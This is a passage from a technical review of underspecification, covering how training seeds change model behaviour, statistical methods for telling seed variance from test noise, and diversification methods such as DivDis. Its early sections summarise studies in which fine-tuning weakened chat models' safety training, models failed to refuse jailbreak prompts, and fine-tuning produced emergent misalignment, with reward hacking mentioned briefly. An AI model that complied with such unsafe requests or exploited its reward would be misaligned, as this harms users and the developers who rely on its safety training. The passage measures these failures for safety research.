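Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a chat model's safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two general question-and-answer datasets, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled.

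Fine-tuning raised this share substantially with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, one model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Random sampling of the models' answers would by itself typically spread five such scores over up to about 5 points. Some of the 9-point range is therefore probably noise, especially as it was the widest of many comparisons.

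A larger experiment separates how often a model fails from which requests it fails on. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of each of 75 pretrained models, with a billion weights each, the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They tested all 150 models on about 3,200 prompts designed to get around such training, and measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. The average correlation between copies of the same pretrained model was 0.984 after correction for sampling noise, whereas a new pretraining seed lowered it to 0.811.

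The seed of the safety training nevertheless accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often models failed overall. The two results are compatible because a correlation isn't affected by differences in average failure rate. If one model fails 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their failure rates across prompts still have a correlation of 1. Changing the order of the examples can therefore make a model somewhat more or less compliant overall while hardly changing which prompts are hardest for it to refuse.

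### Preferences that the data teach directly

Value preferences appear even more stable. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most Democrats in the United States answer one way and most Republicans another. They built 11 training sets, in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, using five combinations of methods.

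The agreement score is the number of a model's answers that match the Democratic majority, divided by the number that match either party's majority. A score of 0.5 means equal agreement with both. Models tended to exaggerate the imbalance in their data. With examples that were 60% Democratic, one model scored 0.72.

Liu and colleagues repeated this experiment with three seeds, which changed the order of the examples, the initial values of the added weights and any random sampling during training. The exaggeration appeared every time. The agreement score's standard deviation across seeds (root mean square over the 11 mixtures) ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and method. On a test of about 100 questions, this is equivalent to one to eight answers switching from one party's to the other's.

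An average over 11 mixtures could hide more variation at one of them. When every example favours the same party, scores are close to 0 or 1 and have little room to vary, so the seed should matter most near an even mixture. If all the variation behind the figure of 0.076 came from a single mixture, the standard deviation there would be about 0.25, but there is no sign of variation that large. One model trained on balanced examples scored between 0.40 and 0.58 across several topics and methods, without a strong preference either way.

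A more serious limitation is that the three seeds were compared only on questions that the training examples had covered in different wording. Because those examples largely specified what the model should prefer, agreement between seeds is much less surprising than it would be after training on insecure code, which doesn't specify how a model should answer other questions.

It is also unclear whether the models had learned political opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options but kept the numbers in place, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too. This amounts to a cue-conflict test between an option's number and its content, and the result suggests that the models relied heavily on the number. The pattern that recurred with every seed may therefore reflect a proxy.

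### Reinforcement learning

The same experiment offers some evidence on how reinforcement learning affects variation between seeds. Each model first learned to imitate example answers. It was then trained either by reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers the model had sampled itself, or directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In two of the three base models, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.064 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.023 and 0.012 after training on pairs. In the third, the standard deviations were about equal (0.025 and 0.023).

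Liu and colleagues suggest that sampling adds randomness, since different seeds lead a model to try different answers and receive different rewards. The same applies to the maze agents. But three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the model here was rewarded for matching a given answer. Studies of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, would be a closer parallel, but ones that report each seed separately are hard to find.

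### Looking for a better solution to the same task

If fine-tuning on harmful data has several solutions, a model might learn the narrow task without the general misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a solution by training a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others raised it again at intervals, which might move the weights from one region of low loss to another.

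Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned. The largest alignment advantage they found was only about 2 points out of 100 on 320 questions about harmful topics, and about 4 on 200 everyday questions. It was 16 to 17 points on a common set of 24 questions, which alone would make the better-aligned run look like a promising alternative. They conclude that they found no meaningfully better-aligned solution at a similar or lower loss.

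The models answered each question at least 50 times, so random variation between answers can hardly explain a 16-point advantage. If all the runs were given the same questions, they probably differed on individual questions in ways that mostly cancelled out over a larger set.

This is good evidence that changing the schedule didn't help in this case, but the search covered only one model and one dataset and didn't vary the seed. Runs with different schedules may all have stayed in the same region of low loss. The 100 BERT models fell into two clusters when only the seed changed, so a search over seeds might find solutions that a search over schedules misses. Training on financial advice also produces strong misalignment, and a weaker training signal might make other solutions easier to reach.

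### Small features of the data

Small differences between datasets can produce results that look like seed effects. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

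The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. Length had strongly affected the result, even though it had nothing to do with whether the advice was safe.

If one group had used the long answers and another the matched ones, each with a single seed, their results would have conflicted, and they might well have blamed chance. A difference in data can't explain conflicting results within a study that trains on identical data with every seed, as Schreiber and Goldstein did. The seed could still change the effect of a feature like length by changing when examples with that feature appear in training. Separating the effects of data and seed would require training on each version of the data with several seeds, and Rao and colleagues report no repeated runs.

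The scoring can mislead in a similar way. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers repeatedly, varying which language model acted as judge and how they counted answers exactly on the threshold. The share scored as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two studies with different judges could therefore get results this far apart even if their models were the same.

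### How few seeds the studies used

Domingues and colleagues produced 104 fine-tuned models, using one seed for each combination of model and dataset. They treat two models as different when the 95% intervals around the models' average scores don't overlap, but, as they point out, those intervals reflect only the choice of test questions. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 0.236 over 13 datasets, and Gemma-3-12B averaged 0.220. If a new seed typically moved the score on one dataset by 0.1, it would move the average by about 0.03, enough to reverse their order.

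Other studies use three seeds but combine the results, so readers can't tell from the combined figures whether the three runs agreed. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the mean of three runs, and part of *Conditional misalignment* (2026) calculates its results across three fine-tuning seeds.

Models with the same overall misalignment rate can still misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same overall rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind. Those pairs differed in their data or base model, but two models that differ only in seed could in principle diverge in the same way, and the overall rate would not show it.

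So far, the seed has mainly affected how strongly fine-tuning changed a chat model and how early in training the change appeared. Changing the seed did not stop ordinary fine-tuning from making models less safe, or reverse the preferences that the data taught directly. But a study with two or three seeds could easily miss a minority of runs that behave quite differently, like the few six-layer models that followed the wrong rule for forming questions.

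## How to measure variation between training runs

D'Amour and colleagues developed a protocol for detecting underspecification and applied it to models that work with photographs, medical images, text and hospital records. Later work has refined the statistics and questioned how much of the variation between runs matters.

### Retraining and stress testing

Researchers retrain a model several times, each time changing something that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed. They confirm that the resulting models do almost equally well on held-out data from the training domain, then compare them on stress tests, which cover behaviour that ordinary testing doesn't. A stress test can use a new kind of data, report results separately for subgroups, or change an input in a controlled way and check how the answer changes.

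Differences between training runs on a stress test are good evidence of underspecification if they are large compared with the differences on ordinary data, hard to predict from scores on ordinary data, and too systematic to be noise. If those scores did predict the stress-test results, a developer could avoid the bad runs by keeping the run that scored best on ordinary data.

Models with similar scores on the ordinary test can differ much more on other data. In genetics, for example, people tend to inherit many variants in clusters, and the variants within a cluster are nearly interchangeable as predictors. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a formula that predicts pressure inside the eye, each using different variants from these clusters. The versions did about equally well on a mostly British population like the one they were fitted to. Their performance varied far more on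 people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

### Photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, each with a different seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights. These runs also used three different schemes for setting the new layer's initial weights, so not all of their variation comes from the seed. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The altered images had the strongest level of each change, and ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

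| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The means and the standard deviations measure different problems. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points. Every run must have lost a great deal, so changing the seed wouldn't recover most of the loss, and a developer would have to change the recipe, perhaps by training on pixelated images. The standard deviation of 2.4 points measures how much accuracy varies between seeds. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 runs would be about 11 points apart, although they would score equally well in ordinary testing. D'Amour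 and colleagues count only this variation as a sign of underspecification, because a recipe that produced the same solution every time could also show a uniform drop.

A small standard deviation doesn't always mean the runs behave alike. With motion blur, ResNet-50 was right only 10% of the time, which leaves little room for the scores to vary. On ObjectNet the scores hardly varied either, but two runs gave different answers to 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is unsurprising, since two runs that both get an image wrong can choose different wrong answers.

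### Eyes, skin and kidneys

The medical studies had fewer runs and much smaller test sets, so noise was a bigger concern. In one, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with different seeds to detect eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. The models' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. Some extra variation was expected by chance, because there were only 287 of those images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. A test that accounted for the difference in test-set size gave a one-sided p-value of 0.007, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Two of the models also differed clearly in how closely their predicted risks matched the actual rate of disease on the new camera type, but hardly at all on the four used in training.

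The evidence from skin images is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues found that ten models that identify skin conditions differed more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. To check whether this was noise, they shuffled the skin-type labels many times and recorded how much the models' accuracy varied within the random groups. For three of the four skin types they tested, accuracy often varied as much in random groups of the same size. Only type IV stood out, with a p-value of 0.03, and four such tests would produce at least one value that low about 11% of the time by chance. The researchers call these results exploratory.

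In a third study, researchers stress-tested models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the time of day in each record and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in their seed both changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. Comparing average accuracy would not have shown most of this difference.

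### Separating test noise from real differences

Suppose an agent goes to the gem with probability *p* in each of *n* independent episodes. The standard error of its measured preference is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which is largest when *p* is 0.5. That is where the maximum of 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 mazes comes from. With 50 episodes, the error can reach 7.1 points. If ten agents all had a true preference of 50%, their measured preferences would typically span about 5 points with 1,000 episodes each and about 22 points with 50.

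The variance of the measured preferences is roughly the real variance between agents plus the noise variance, so subtracting the noise variance gives an estimate of the real variance. For example, suppose agents tested on 50 episodes each have measured preferences near 50%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The noise has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, so the real standard deviation between agents is about √(8² − 7.1²), or 3.7 points.

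Adding test cases reduces test noise but not real differences between runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used this to check their results on a speech-recognition model fine-tuned with six seeds. They measured the ratio of the error rate for the worst-served accent to the error rate for the best-served one. When they enlarged the test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 and balanced the accents, the error bar for a single model became nine times narrower. The standard deviation of the ratio across seeds hardly changed, falling from 1.27 to 1.22, so test noise can't have been the main cause of the variation.

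That error bar comes from resampling the test recordings, and it shows only how precisely the test measured one model. On another test, the model had its highest error rate on Black speakers. The 95% interval for that rate was 1.76 points wide in a single run, but the rate varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds.

### The case that most variation is harmless

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) argues that the variation people usually see between seeds is mostly test noise. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

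Jordan split the test images in half to check whether the highest-scoring runs were really better. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. Choosing the best seed would therefore have barely improved accuracy on new images.

Jordan also derived an estimate of the real variance between runs:

(*n*/(*n* − 1)) × [Var(accuracy) − (1/*n*²) Σ *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)]

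Here *n* is the number of test images and *p_i* is the share of runs that classify image *i* correctly. The sum gives the variance that would occur if each run's result on each image were a separate toss of a biased coin. Any variance beyond that means that runs that do well on some images tend to do well on others. For the CIFAR-10 networks, separate coin tosses would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 observed. The estimated real standard deviation was only 0.033. The proof doesn't depend on what the score measures, so the same formula would work for the objects that maze agents choose.

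This is a strong argument against reading much into small differences on an ordinary test, but Jordan found that it doesn't hold when the test data differ from the training data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images, 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, and about 0.18 on both ObjectNet and another set of unusual images. Jordan says the reason for the increase is unknown. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar contrast. Random errors could easily explain the variation among their ResNet-50 networks on ordinary ImageNet (p = 0.203) but not on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

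A seed that yields high accuracy on one kind of unusual data doesn't necessarily do so on another. In Jordan's experiment, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on another test set with many drawings, but almost none of the variance on ObjectNet.

Even 0.257 points is small compared with the differences between the maze agents or the 100 BERT models. Drawings differ from photographs in many ways, and one run may do better on some drawings while another does better on others, so their differences may partly cancel out in an average over thousands. A cue-conflict test focuses on one choice, so it can reveal a much larger difference. The speech model falls in between. Its six seeds differed by 0.04 points in word error rate on recordings similar to its training data, and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied public collection. The seed that scored best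 on the familiar recordings scored worst on Common Voice.

### Claims that one model is better than another

Variation between seeds also matters when researchers compare two recipes after training each one once. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, examined this for medical imaging. A standard comparison divides the difference between two scores by a standard error, SE, that reflects the limited number of test cases. They replaced SE² with

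SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²

where δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods.

If each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points. Even with an unlimited test set, a method that leads by 1 point has about a 24% chance of being no better than the other. The lead must be about 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%. In the simulations, which also included ordinary test noise, leads generally had to exceed 3 points.

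The figure of 1 point may be too high for large test sets. Sanchez and colleagues took it from studies with 16 to 188 test cases. Jordan's analysis implies that much of the variation between seeds on so few cases could be test noise. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that overall variation would probably be smaller with more cases, though it could remain large within subgroups.

### Showing every run

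An average can also describe a model that the training recipe never produces. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, using three seeds. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a set of reasoning questions. Their mean is 73.8, more than two points from the nearest run. A plot with one dot per run would show that two runs scored almost the same and one scored much lower, which the standard deviation of 4.4 doesn't show.

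Before this experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks comparing training data and schedules with one run each. Every difference they had interpreted was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between seeds, and they had to withdraw five conclusions. To detect a true difference Δ between two recipes with 90% power, they calculate that each recipe needs about

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 4.4, that is 11 runs per recipe for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2.

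Three runs also give only a rough estimate of σ. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and it assumes a normal distribution, which would be wrong if the results formed two clusters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may fail, but one failure in three runs is compatible with any failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

How much the seed matters depends on what one measures. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning was between 132 and 152 words. Anyone studying an agent's preferences therefore has to measure directly how much those preferences vary, since its accuracy could vary much more or much less.

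### Finding the source of the variation

Once runs are known to differ, the next step is to find out which random choice is responsible. Training a model with each combination of several sets of initial weights and several data orders, as in the parentheses and city experiments, can show this. If models with the same initial weights behave alike whatever the data order, the weights are responsible, and the reverse pattern points to the order.

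The same design can compare the effect of the seed with that of a deliberate choice. Ginjala and colleagues combined three seeds with three levels of audio compression. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, while compression accounted for 8%. But compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in the gender and age gaps.

Yang and Park found that neither factor explained the results. When that happens, one run per combination isn't enough to tell whether particular combinations matter or training is very sensitive to any change.

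Jordan's experiments make extreme sensitivity to the initial weights a serious possibility. In fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when the weights, data order and image alterations all varied. Jordan then multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. After long training, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, almost as many as two networks with entirely different seeds (5.19%).

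Researchers could use a similar nudge to resolve the uncertainty in a crossed experiment, repeating each combination a few times and changing one weight very slightly each time. If the repeats differed as much as runs with new seeds, the variation would have no particular source. If they agreed, the combination itself would affect the result.

### Rare outcomes

If a fraction *r* of runs shows some behaviour, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a behaviour that occurs in one run in 500, this chance falls to 5% at about 1,500 runs, which would take about 1,000 processor hours in the simplified maze and 60,000 in the original.

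When a study finds no examples, the same formula gives the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible. Setting (1 − *r*)^*n* to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Runs with no example | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

A single example also gives a rough estimate. Agent-439 was the only one of its kind among the 512 white-line agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, so the 95% interval for the rate runs from about one in 20,000 to one in 92. If the true rate were exactly one in 512, a second batch of 512 agents would contain no such agent 37% of the time, so failing to find another would be weak evidence against that rate.

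The interval also assumes that the researchers chose the behaviour before looking at the results, but they found this agent by searching 11 tests for anything unusual. The 512 agents took 5,632 preference tests in total, enough for noise alone to produce a deviation of about 6 points somewhere, though Agent-439 deviated far more than that. To estimate properly how often such agents arise, researchers would need to define the behaviour first and then count the cases in a new batch.

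Rare behaviours can be much more common as a group than individually. If a training recipe could produce ten independent kinds of odd behaviour, each in one run in 500, about 2% of its agents would show at least one. The combined rate therefore matters more than the individual rates to a developer who worries about any unintended goal.

### When full retraining is too expensive

The usual substitute for retraining a large model is to retrain a small one. This can reveal possible ways for runs to differ and help researchers design tests, but the large model may vary by a different amount. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, so testing only the smaller model would have made the seed seem almost irrelevant. The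 speech model showed the opposite trend. Its range on Common Voice was 8.57 points with 2 billion weights and 2.66 with 8 billion, though the larger version had only three seeds, and using fewer seeds also tends to narrow the range.

Repeating only the fine-tuning can't show what a different pretraining run would have changed. D'Amour and colleagues measured the effects of both stages by pretraining BERT five times and fine-tuning each pretrained model 20 times. They report a statistic, *F*, that compares the variance between pretrained models with the variance among the fine-tuning runs of each model. With 20 fine-tuning runs per model, the pretraining seed's share of the total variance is roughly (*F* − 1)/(*F* + 19).

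By this estimate, the pretraining seed accounts for about 16% of the variance in accuracy on HANS, the test of sentence pairs that exposed the word-overlap shortcut, so repeated fine-tuning of a single pretrained model would have revealed most of the variation. On a task that matches pronouns to people, the pretraining seed's share was about 26% for reliance on gender stereotypes and 71% for ordinary accuracy. Five pretrained copies are too few for precise estimates, but the share clearly depends on the behaviour, and a developer with only one pretrained model can't tell whether it is large or small.

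A third substitute is to train two or three models and measure how often they disagree. Jordan proves an earlier theorem that if the runs are calibrated as a group, two runs disagree, on average, as often as each is wrong. Calibration here means, for example, that among images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% are cats. Where this holds, one can use the disagreement rate to estimate the error rate on new data without knowing the right answers.

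Disagreement between runs was a poor estimate of their error rate in the image experiments of D'Amour and colleagues. Their ResNet-50 networks were wrong on 24% of ordinary ImageNet images but disagreed on only 16%. For BiT, whose runs all shared the same pretraining, the figures were 14% and 6%. On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 networks were wrong 74% of the time and disagreed 51% of the time. Runs of one recipe share many of their mistakes, so their agreement overstates their accuracy. Disagreement is more informative because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate.

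An agent's choice between two objects has no correct answer, so agreement between agents only suggests that the preference is common. Even that evidence is weak when there are few runs. If two agents both go for the gem, as many as 78% of the agents trained with the same recipe could still prefer something else.

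## Training models to find the alternative solutions on purpose

If nearly every training run learns to use colour, a researcher could retrain with hundreds of new seeds without getting a model that uses shape instead. Several groups have therefore changed the training procedure to produce a set of models that fit the same labels in different ways. A person can then use a little new information to pick one.

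### Heads that have to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. The method gives a network several output layers, or heads, which each give their own answer but share the rest of the network. It needs labelled training examples, in which the cues may always agree, and unlabelled examples from the conditions where the model will be used, in which the cues sometimes conflict.

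The loss has three terms:

Σ L_label(*f_i*) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(*f_i*, *f_j*) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(*f_i*)

The first is the usual cross-entropy of each head *f_i* on the labelled examples. The second is the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads on the unlabelled examples, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

L_MI = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log(*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)))

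Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of unlabelled examples to which one head answers *a* and the other *b*. The third term compares how often a head gives each answer with the expected proportions, which are usually those of the training labels. Without it, a head could satisfy the second term by giving every unlabelled example the same answer. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

Suppose the training images are red circles, labelled 0, and blue squares, labelled 1. The unlabelled images also include red squares and blue circles, with all four combinations equally common. A head that has learned the training labels could follow any of four rules for the new combinations. The last column of the table shows the information each rule shares with a head that uses colour.

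| Rule of the second head | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Shared with a colour head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Shape | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 only if blue and square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 bits |
| 1 if blue or square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 bits |

Two colour heads both output 0 on half of the images and both output 1 on the other half. Each half contributes ½ × log₂(½ / ¼), which is half a bit, so the total is one bit. A colour head and a shape head give each of the four pairs of outputs a quarter of the time, as often as two unrelated heads would, so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. The second term therefore favours the pair that uses different cues.

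A head that contradicted the colour head on every image would also share one bit of information with it, since either head's answer reveals the other's. A classifier and its exact opposite rely on the same feature even though they always disagree, which is why Lee and colleagues chose mutual information.

To choose between the heads, a person labels a few of the unlabelled images on which they differ most. In the example, one label on a red square is enough: 1 means shape and 0 means colour. Labelling images at random is less efficient because half of them show no conflict, but five random labels would still include a conflict 97% of the time. For imperfect heads, Lee and colleagues prove that

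*m* = 2(ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to find the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next. With two heads, a gap of 0.5 and δ at 5%, that is about 35 labels. With 64 heads it is only about 63, so extra heads cost few labels.

### How well the heads find the intended cue

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They removed every training image of a water bird on land or a land bird on water, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest score, where random guessing would get 50%. An ordinarily trained model got 7.0%, while DivDis, with two heads and 16 extra labels, got 82.4%.

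The extra labels don't explain this gain. When the researchers trained two networks independently and used labels to choose between them, the score was 36.0%, because changing the seed had not produced a good alternative.

The method also worked on MNLI, the sentence pairs used to fine-tune the 100 BERT models, in a version where negation words perfectly predicted contradiction. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.8% to 71.5%. DivDis beat ordinary training in three of four tests on photographs of celebrities. In the fourth, where wavy hair always went with high cheekbones, it scored 67.1% on the worst group, against 71.9% for ordinary training.

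DivDis helped less when the cues occurred naturally in the data. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain that doctors have already inserted, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. For patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### Two other ways to force a difference

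Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train whole models one after another. The first model learns normally. The second learns the same labels but has an additional loss on each unlabelled example:

−log(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to label 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The loss is zero when disagreement is certain and grows as disagreement becomes less likely. Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two binary cues, that the best second model uses only shape if the first model has learned colour and the unlabelled data include the missing combinations.

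In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit always matched its label in training. On digits of random colour, ordinary training scored 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of the new method's two models scored 90.2%. In a harder task, each image joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the new method raised accuracy on the photographs from 50.0% to 73.3%. Accuracy reached only 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

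Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, need no unlabelled data while training. They compare models through their input gradients, which show how much a model's top score would change if each part of its input changed slightly. Their penalty is the sum, over all training examples and pairs of models, of

∇*g_i* · ∇*g_j*

where ∇*g_i* is the gradient of model *i*. If the input were just two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, a pure colour model might have the gradient (1, 0) and a pure shape model (0, 1). Their product is 0, while two colour models have a product of 1.

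The main test used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph of an object. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each set when only one picture predicts the label. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
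| Ordinary, with only that picture predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary, 32 seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 32 models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |

Teney and colleagues repeated the ordinary training five times, and all 160 networks relied on the digit alone. Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large outputs, didn't help either. A reviewer asked whether the new method was "just a fancy random search". Teney and colleagues replied that it adds no randomness, and that it increases the differences between solutions reached from different starting points, which changing the seed alone doesn't do.

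The gradient penalty may not scale well, though. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented it for collages with twice the width and height, 16 models found only the digit. DivDis with four heads still scored 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing.

### The mix of unlabelled examples

A method that compares answers on unlabelled images could not separate colour from shape if the two cues also agreed in all of those images. The share of images where the cues conflict matters too. A colour head and a shape head are independent only if the cues conflict in half of the unlabelled images. If they conflict in three quarters, the heads disagree so often that each one's answer helps predict the other's, and they share about 0.19 bits of information. A second head could then share no information with the colour head by following shape on two thirds of the conflict images and colour on the rest. The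 loss does not determine which images fall into which group, so the disagreement need not correspond to any cue a person would recognize.

The method of Pagliardini and colleagues trains a second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled image, which suits a set where the two cues always conflict. With a balanced set, it also pushes the second model to contradict the first on images where both cues point to the right answer.

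Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed this pattern on the joined digits and vehicles in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. DivDis did best when half of the unlabelled images were conflicts, and the method of Pagliardini and colleagues did best when all of them were. With other mixes, each method lost up to 30 percentage points, and adjusting the strength of the penalty or the number of models didn't make up for the loss. This is a problem in practice because someone who doesn't know the rival cue can't count how often it conflicts with the intended one.

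Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken this requirement in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their method, ACE, trains two heads to disagree only on the unlabelled examples where they are already closest to disagreeing. For example, if there are 1,000 unlabelled examples and the user sets the minimum share of conflicts to 10%, ACE picks the 50 examples most likely to get a 0 from the first head and a 1 from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It then trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It leaves the other examples alone, so the heads can agree on them.

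Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and language datasets with three seeds each. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when a tenth of the examples were conflicts, but its accuracy fell as conflicts became more common. With a minimum of 50%, it did best when at least half the examples were conflicts and poorly when fewer were. Users therefore still have to guess roughly how common conflicts are, although Daniels and colleagues propose estimating this from the loss on held-out data, which needs no new labels.

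### Too many ways to disagree

A large network can give almost any answers to images outside its training data. With two possible labels, 20 unlabelled images can be labelled in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million. Benoit and colleagues prove that nearly twice as many classifiers as there are images can all disagree with one another on at least half of the images, while none does better than chance. Asking for disagreement alone therefore can't explain why these methods find classifiers that rely on shape, or on the vehicle in the photograph. The network's inductive bias must make such solutions easier to reach than the arbitrary ones.

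The choice of network therefore mattered a great deal. On Waterbirds and a set of household objects, changing from the best pretrained network to the second best lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled images. With one unlabelled set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. With another, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0%.

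Adding more models or heads doesn't reliably help. Benoit and colleagues went from two to five without meaningful improvement, and DivDis got worse when they used as many as 64. But on the collages, Teney and colleagues found more of the predictive pictures with 96 models than with eight, and Lee and colleagues call the correct number of heads crucial, since two heads can't represent four cues separately. The collages are built to contain four cues, but in a real task nobody knows the number in advance, and finding two good alternatives doesn't rule out a third.

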